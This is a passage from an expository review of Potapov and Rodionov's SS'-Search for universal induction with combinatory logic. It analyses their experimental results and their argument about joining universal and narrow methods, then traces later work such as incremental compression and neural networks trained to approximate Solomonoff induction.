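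| Four-bit blocks written twice: 00000000, 00010001, …, 11111111 | $S$ = `SSbBBM`, models 0000, 0001, …, 1111 | $S$ = `BBB(BM)`, $S'$ = `B(SJCK)` |
| Mirror-symmetric strings: 159951, 248842, 678876, … | failed | $S$ = `B(S(BST))M`, $S'$ = `JKK` |
| Third and fourth symbols equal: 307718, 012232, 689956, … | failed | $S$ = `KBbW`, $S'$ = `BK` |

Both methods did well on the doubled blocks, succeeding in 25% of runs. The last two sets use the digits 0 to 9 as ten symbols with no numerical meaning.

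The mirror-symmetric strings show how much such short programs can do. Here `JKK` computes the model of 159951:

```
JKK159951
→ KK(K51)9951
→ K9951
→ 951
```

`J` puts the first two digits into a bracket, `K` discards the bracket, and the remaining `K` discards one of the two 9s. The representation then rebuilds the string from 951:

```
B(S(BST))M951
→ S(BST)(M9)51
→ S(T5)(M95)1
→ T51(M951)
→ 15(9951)
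```

Some steps here apply two rules at once. The system ignores brackets when it reads off the result, so 15(9951) counts as 159951. The same programs work for any six digits with mirror symmetry. For 123456, which has no such symmetry, `JKK` returns 356 and the representation turns this into 653356. The mismatch with the original again shows that the model is wrong.

The result for ten copies of 11100101 is less impressive. SS'-Search's solution is 17 symbols long, 7 for `W110010` and 10 for the models, not counting $S'$, which the criterion leaves out. RSearch's is 44. But using the string itself as the representation, with empty models, takes only 8 symbols, and Potapov and Rodionov recognize this as the optimal solution if empty models are allowed. SS'-Search could not have found it, because every rewriting rule leaves at least one symbol, so $S'$ can't return an empty model. The `W`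 doesn't shorten the representation either, since the plain string `1110010` is just as long and also gives 11100101 when followed by 1.

`KBbW` reduces to `BW`, because `K` keeps `B` and discards `b`. On the doubled blocks, the two methods found the same representation in different forms. Both `SSbBBM` and `BBB(BM)` reduce to `B(B(BM))`, which is shorter than either. So the genetic search found programs that work, but didn't always simplify them.

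RSearch's failure on the random strings may have had as much to do with the criterion as with the search. With the model 10111, its representation produces 0101101010111, three edits away from the first string. If an edit counted for no more than a model symbol, this solution would need at most 8 symbols, compared with 12 for the exact model. The other two models listed in the paper also come within three edits of their strings. Inexact solutions would then score better on the criterion for these strings. An edit should count for more than a model symbol, because its position must also be recorded, but the paper doesn't report the weights.

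### Why the pair was easier to find

Potapov and Rodionov attribute RSearch's difficulty with the repeated string to the small steps in which genetic programming improves a solution. Lengthening the representation from `1110` to `11100` would bring it closer to the optimum. But with the old models it produces 111000101, so all ten models also have to change before the longer representation improves the solution. In SS'-Search, only $S'$ has to change.

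This explanation of SS'-Search's success is plausible, but it differs from the one in the estimates of search effort, which assume that the search goes through all candidates in order. By those estimates, the solution SS'-Search found should be easier for RSearch to find. With $S$ = `W110010`, RSearch has to try two one-symbol models for each of ten strings, or 20 trials per representation. SS'-Search has to find a six-symbol $S'$ among about 1.8 million, ignoring brackets. In an exhaustive search, SS'-Search would therefore have nearly 90,000 times as many candidates as RSearch, but in the genetic version SS'-Search found this solution and RSearch missed it.

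The estimates also favour RSearch on the doubled blocks, because trying all 16 four-bit models for each of the 16 strings takes 256 trials per representation, while $S'$ has 161,051 five-symbol candidates. The estimates clearly favour SS'-Search on the random strings and on those with equal third and fourth symbols, where the models are long and $S'$ has only two symbols. The experiments are therefore evidence that searching for a pair helps this particular genetic algorithm, but they don't test the estimates.

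They also don't measure how much it helps. The paper concludes that SS'-Search is "much more efficient", but gives no running times or numbers of candidates tried. The only success rate it reports is the 25% on the doubled blocks, and it doesn't give the number of runs. So readers can't tell whether RSearch failed on the mirror-symmetric strings after a few short runs or many long ones.

Potapov and Rodionov made small test sets by hand, each with one simple regularity. Several of the combinators suit these regularities well. `M` and `W` repeat things, which doubled blocks, mirror symmetry and equal neighbours require. Potapov and Rodionov describe the system as unbiased towards any specific task and intended it only to check the theory.

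### The sets that defeated it

SS'-Search failed on many other regularities that look simple. The paper gives three examples:

- 1221333, 3331221333, 2233313331333 and 22122122122, which consist of the blocks 1, 22 and 333 in varying order
- 00, 11, 000, 111 and 0000, which repeat one symbol a varying number of times
- 491234, 568485, 278412, 307183 and 098710, whose first and last symbols are equal

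Potapov and Rodionov attribute the failures partly to varying length, which can require complicated programs in combinatory logic. A program that repeats a symbol a given number of times, for instance, has to read the number from the model and keep count.

The strings with equal first and last symbols all have six digits, so varying length can't be the reason there. A solution does exist, in which `W(BB(BB(BB(BBT))))` turns 49123 into 491234 by adding a copy of the first digit at the end, and `B(B(B(BK)))` removes the last digit again. But these two programs have 15 symbols between them, while the pair for mirror symmetry has 9. With 19 symbols in the alphabet, six more symbols mean about 47 million times as many pairs for an exhaustive search. There may be a shorter solution, but in this one, moving a symbol past four others takes a separate pair of `B`s for each symbol it passes.

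## The argument that general AI must join universal and narrow methods

Potapov and Rodionov admitted that SS'-Search is far from efficient universal induction. They saw it as a small step in a larger argument about how to build general AI. Potapov, Rodionov and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, had already set out most of that argument, and the introduction to the 2014 paper added specialization to it. It runs as follows:

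- A fixed set of narrow methods cannot learn arbitrary regularities.
- Universal models can learn them, but are far too slow.
- A better reference machine helps only with simple regularities.
- No method is faster on all data, but a method can be much faster on some data and still be universal.
- A general system should therefore build its own narrow methods.

### Fixed sets of narrow methods

The 2012 paper responds to a view that Hart and Goertzel put forward in 2008 when describing OpenCog, a software framework for combining many AI methods in one system. They pointed out that no part of the brain is particularly intelligent on its own, yet the parts produce human-level intelligence when they work together in the right architecture. They added that nobody knew how intelligent a system could become if it integrated the best existing algorithms.

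Potapov and Rodionov conclude that narrow functions, however they are combined, will never add up to a universal intelligence. Each practical learning algorithm can express only some regularities, so a system built from such algorithms is limited in the concepts it can represent. They compare these systems to the automata of earlier centuries, which could each carry out only one built-in procedure. Computers became possible only with the mathematical idea of a machine that can run any program.

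Taken literally, this is false. The combinator `K` can only discard, and `S` can only copy and rearrange, but together they can express any program. The 2014 paper makes a weaker claim, that a fixed set of modules is insufficient if nothing extends it automatically. If a system can assemble its parts into arbitrary new programs, its model space is universal, but it has to search that space. The 2012 paper allows for this route, saying that one could either make cognitive architectures universal or make universal models efficient.

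It is also debatable whether general intelligence has to be universal. Potapov and colleagues argue that natural perception can learn stimuli with almost arbitrary regularities, whereas it is always easy to find stimuli that a machine vision system with a restricted representation can't handle. "Almost arbitrary" is too strong, because a short program can generate pseudorandom digits, and nobody discovers the program by looking at them. But people can also write programs and work through them on paper, so they can represent regularities that they don't easily perceive.

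### Universal models and cognitive bias

Solomonoff's method has no such gaps. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learning Universal Predictors* that if the shortest program for a stream of data has $N$ bits, the predictor makes fewer than $N$ errors and then predicts the rest perfectly. The difficulty is the amount of computation required. For an image of a few million bits, Potapov and colleagues count far more than $10^{100{,}000}$ alternatives.

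Potapov and colleagues largely accept the objection that a method nobody can run has no capabilities, and call universal models only a small step forward as long as they remain inefficient. They also find existing models incomplete, including AIXI, which extends Solomonoff induction to an agent that chooses actions. If two time-limited versions of AIXI play rock–paper–scissors repeatedly, the one with more computing power wins, although its opponent could draw on average by choosing at random.

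Potapov and Rodionov nevertheless want to start from a universal model and make it efficient without losing universality. They begin with an imaginary agent called Ideal Minimal Intelligence, which has none of the known defects and can optimize itself. Even this agent would be impractical, because it would need to act in the world for a very long time to learn how to improve itself, and might have to repeat the whole of evolution.

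To shorten this process, they propose building in a "cognitive bias" of prior information about the world and search shortcuts. They interpret the familiar cognitive functions as parts of this bias. Perception uses representations that suit common regularities. Planning reuses the results of earlier searches instead of starting again at every step. Memory stores models for later use, and attention directs computation to the most informative or important data. In their view, none of these functions lets an ideal universal agent do anything new, but they all save time or experience. The bias would be so large that the universal core might be almost invisible.

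Potapov and colleagues treat values the same way. They argue that nobody can precisely specify friendliness in advance for an unbiased agent, so the agent must either start with a strong bias or learn better values during its lifetime. Potapov and Rodionov discuss this in a separate paper on universal empathy.

### A better reference machine

The most direct way to build in a bias is to choose a reference machine in which useful programs are short, though Potapov and Rodionov expect this to help only with simple regularities.

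Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give reasons to think a reference machine can do more. They let the machine consult a store of background information, $q$, such as a copy of the web, so that something very complicated can have a short description. For instance, a program can specify the text of *Hamlet* just by giving its location. A short program could also download a programming language, software libraries and data, and assemble a state-of-the-art predictor from them.

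They prove a bound on how much any other predictor can gain over Solomonoff induction with access to $q$:

$$L(M^q, x) - L(\mu_p, x) \le MI^q(p : x) + c$$

Here $L$ is the total log loss on the data $x$, which is high when a predictor gives low probability to what happens. $M^q$ is Solomonoff's predictor with access to $q$, and $\mu_p$ is any predictor, where $p$ is its code. The term $MI^q(p:x)$ measures how much information $p$ contains about $x$ that is not available from $q$, and $c$ depends only on the machine. So another predictor can do substantially better than $M^q$ only if its code contains information about the data that $q$ lacks.

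The theorem allows unlimited computing time, so it doesn't refute Potapov and Rodionov, whose concern is speed. But it shows that their premise depends on keeping the reference machine fixed. A machine that accumulates knowledge can give short codes to regularities that were once complex, but something has to find those regularities first. In Potapov and Rodionov's approach, the search for representations does this. A representation $S$ is itself a kind of reference machine, designed for one class of data.

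### Faster on some data, universal on all

Giving half the computing time to a narrow method and half to universal search is an easy way to gain speed on some data without losing universality. The combination finds everything that either would find alone, in at most twice the time.

Potapov and Rodionov mention and reject this arrangement, in which universal search runs alongside practical methods as a last resort. It preserves universality in theory, but the universal half would rarely achieve anything, since with half the computing time the 36-year search for a 50-bit program would take 72 years. They instead want universal methods to construct narrow methods, which then handle most problems. Constructing them also takes a search, which is worthwhile only if enough similar data arrive later, as in mass induction.

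A more fundamental objection comes from the No Free Lunch theorems, which concern what we can infer about new data from past data. Ebtekar and colleagues consider functions that map the integers from 0 to 18 to integers in the same range. Suppose we know that $f(4) = 4$, $f(8) = 8$ and $f(11) = 11$. Then $19^{16}$ functions fit, and $19^{15}$ of them give each possible value of $f(0)$. If we treat all functions as equally likely, we learn nothing about $f(0)$ from the three observations.

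They show that the same holds across problems. Even complete knowledge of many past problems doesn't determine which function the next one will involve, so a system can't learn from experience alone which narrow methods it will need and has to begin with some bias. Universal induction is biased towards functions with short programs, which most of the functions in the count don't have. Potapov and Rodionov's argument therefore depends on the world's regularities being mostly simple relative to what the system already knows. Ebtekar and colleagues defend a bias of this kind by arguing that we have no way to find the methods that would beat it, so we could never use them.

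### Building narrow methods automatically

The 2012 paper mostly asks researchers to describe cognitive functions mathematically and add them to a universal model one at a time. It also expresses the hope that a system might eventually invent its own search shortcuts, but gives no theory of how it could do so efficiently. The 2014 paper proposes specialization as the mechanism. A system that could specialize its own induction procedure would not depend on people to supply each new module.

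But a specializer strong enough to turn exhaustive search into direct computation would have to discover deep properties of programs, which seems to require general intelligence. Potapov and Rodionov leave open whether human intelligence owes its generality to specialization or its ability to specialize to generality. If the latter is true, their proposal would be circular, because it would presuppose the general intelligence it is supposed to produce.

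The circle need not be vicious, because a weak specializer could improve itself a little and use the result to improve itself further, as Potapov and Rodionov suggest for the third projection. The 2012 paper gives reasons for caution about how quickly this would work. In it, Potapov and colleagues discuss the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the change will increase its future rewards. They object that an agent that learns by induction can rarely prove such things. They call for a "softer" theory of self-optimization but don't provide one.

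### From complete to partial specialization

Potapov and Rodionov next turned to probabilistic programming, in which a programmer writes a program that makes random choices and produces data, and a general inference engine infers from observed data which choices probably produced them. If the program generates arbitrary programs, the engine performs a form of universal induction. In 2015, they and Vita Batishcheva built engines that use simulated annealing and genetic programming to search for the best choices.

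In their 2018 paper on genetic algorithms, Potapov and Rodionov concede that exact, complete specialization is impossible when the generative model is Turing-complete. They also doubt that even an approximate inverse of a universal machine could produce good programs without search. They propose partial specialization, in which the program still searches but uses information about the task to choose better candidates.

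They tested this with a neural network that takes two candidate solutions and the parameters of the task, and proposes a new candidate. A genetic algorithm used the network in place of its usual random recombination. For comparison, they trained another network to give the answer directly from the parameters, which corresponds to complete specialization. The tasks differed in how well each approach worked:

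| Task | Direct network | Genetic algorithm with trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Minimizing quadratic functions of five variables | good but imperfect answers | faster and more precise than an ordinary genetic algorithm |
| Solving five linear equations | failed to learn a good mapping | much faster than an ordinary genetic algorithm, but slightly less precise on average |
| Finding the weights of a simple classifier | almost optimal | not needed |

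The best degree of specialization thus depended on the task. Both networks did badly on tasks outside the range they were trained on. A version that took one candidate performed about as well as the version that took two, so recombination added little and the improvement came mainly from using the task's parameters. Each family of tasks also needed its own network, trained on random examples, so the experiments don't show a general system specializing itself.

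Potapov (2018) restated the larger argument in a Moscow talk, *Universality and efficient inference*. Potapov claimed that any approach that doesn't address efficient universal induction will most likely end up as another narrow AI. In the slides, Potapov called better reference machines and better search methods "still not enough", then said the same of specialization and gave partial specialization as the next step. Potapov also saw a trend towards universal induction in deep learning, where researchers were adding external memory to neural networks, but thought that gradient descent, the usual training method, was insufficient to learn algorithms.

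Potapov, by then also affiliated with the company SingularityNET, planned to combine probabilistic programming and deep learning with OpenCog, the system whose rationale the 2012 paper had criticized. His plan is compatible with that criticism because he regarded OpenCog's way of representing knowledge as Turing-complete. Joining OpenCog meant taking the other route the 2012 paper had left open, which was to start from a cognitive architecture and make it universal.

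### Franz and incremental compression

The 2014 paper seems to have had little influence outside a small circle. Le, Baydin and Wood had "compiled" probabilistic programs into neural networks, which Potapov and Rodionov considered a loose form of the same specialization. But Potapov and Rodionov remarked in 2018 that the three seemed not to know their work. The clearest influence was on Arthur Franz, then an independent researcher in Odessa.

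Franz (2015), in *Toward Tractable Universal Induction Through Recursive Program Learning*, drew a different conclusion from the same contrast between universal and narrow methods. Narrow AI solves complex tasks of one kind, while people solve simpler tasks of many kinds. Franz therefore proposed that researchers first solve all simple induction problems and then gradually move to more complex ones.

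To test this, Franz ran every Turing machine with two states (about a million machines) or three states (about ten billion), which produced 210 and 43,295 different output strings. A program then tried to compress the strings by combining four elementary functions, such as one that repeats a symbol and one that counts upwards. It succeeded on all the strings from two-state machines and on about 80% of a sample of 200 from three-state machines. Franz acknowledged that the program was itself narrow in several respects. Franz's paper cites Potapov and Rodionov's 2013 work on combinators but not SS'-Search, which Franz and colleagues credited only later, in their theory of incremental compression.

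That theory applies the idea of paired programs repeatedly. One pair removes a regularity from a string and leaves a shorter remainder, the next pair does the same to the remainder, and so on. If a string has $s$ regularities, with programs $f_1, \dots, f_s$ that restore them, and a final remainder $r_s$, the costs compare as follows:

$$2^{K(r_s)} \prod_{i=1}^{s} 2^{l(f_i)} \quad \text{for one complete search}, \qquad 2^{K(r_s)} + \sum_{i=1}^{s} 2^{l(f_i)} \quad \text{for an incremental one}$$

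With five regularities of 10 bits each and a 10-bit remainder, a complete search has about $10^{18}$ candidates and an incremental search about 6,000. These estimates ignore running time and assume that the search can always keep the first regularity it finds. Franz and colleagues also describe a more general algorithm that explores alternatives at each step. Its proven running time is again exponential in the combined length of all the pairs, so it loses most of the advantage.

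Their implementation, WILLIAM, has compressed simple sequences, recognized geometric shapes and learned to play tic-tac-toe without being designed for the game. They concede that the method may not be universal, because some data may have no regularities that can be removed one at a time. But they think such regularities are common in our world, and say their work may be "a compression theory for our universe". This compromise differs from Potapov and Rodionov's because it gives up a guarantee of universality to gain speed on the data that people care about.

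### Networks trained to imitate universal induction

Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind took a more direct approach. They ran random programs on a universal machine and trained neural networks to predict each next symbol of the outputs. Limits on program length, running time and output length kept the computation needed to generate the data finite. In theory, a network that learned these data perfectly would make the same predictions as a limited version of Solomonoff's method, and its predictions would approach those of the full version as the limits were relaxed.

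Training a single network in advance replaces running a new search for each string, much as $S'$ replaces MSearch. But the network outputs probabilities rather than programs, so its success wouldn't show that Potapov and Rodionov were wrong to doubt that a universal machine can be inverted directly.

In practice, larger networks did better, and large Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, transferred what they had learned to other tasks. The largest Transformers and the largest recurrent networks matched the optimal predictor on a simpler class of data for which that predictor is known. Ebtekar and colleagues describe two later extensions of the approach. Cowsik and colleagues (2026) let the generator of random programs evolve along with the predictor, and Shaw and colleagues (2026) trained a network to approximate the minimum description length principle.

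A network that only approximates the ideal predictor can lose much of its universality. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* gives a precise account of this. Let $w$ be the prior weight of an environment, roughly $2^{-K}$ if its shortest description has $K$ bits, and let $\eta$ measure how far the network is from the ideal predictor overall. The network's total squared error in that environment is at most of the order of

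$$\log \frac{1}{w} + \frac{\eta}{w}$$

The ideal predictor's error bound has only the first term. For an environment with a 30-bit description, the second term is about a billion times $\eta$, and for infinitely many environments the bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor. But the weighted average of the extra error over all environments is at most about $0.7\,\eta$. A network can therefore do very well on average and still fail badly on rare kinds of data, which are the cases where a universal method was supposed to help.

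### The argument in 2026

Today's general models came from training large neural networks on enormous amounts of data, not from specializing a universal search. Ebtekar and colleagues see preliminary evidence that such models roughly approximate Solomonoff induction, while *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that they do not and that further progress requires building explicit symbolic models. Either way, the history supports Potapov and Rodionov's conclusion that machines should build their own representations. In computer vision, learned features displaced the hand-designed feature points that they used as an example. The history gives less support to their premise about reference machines, since a trained model contains so much knowledge that a short request can specify a complicated program. Language models now write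 specialized programs on request, and those programs run without the model. This is close to what Potapov and Rodionov wanted from specialization, but it lacks specialization's guarantee of correctness, so one has to test the programs, as SS'-Search does when it rebuilds each string.

The premise that a method can improve on some data and remain general elsewhere has held up best. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* quantifies it for fine-tuning, the further training of a general model on particular tasks. If the tasks make up a millionth of the original training distribution, the bound on the extra error for them contains a term on the order of a million times $\eta$. If developers draw a tenth of the fine-tuning data from these tasks and the rest from the original distribution, and the model reaches the same overall accuracy, that term falls to about $10\,\eta$, while the corresponding term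 for the original distribution rises only to about $1.1\,\eta$. In this case, however, developers decide which tasks get extra data, whereas Potapov and Rodionov wanted the system to find out for itself where to specialize.
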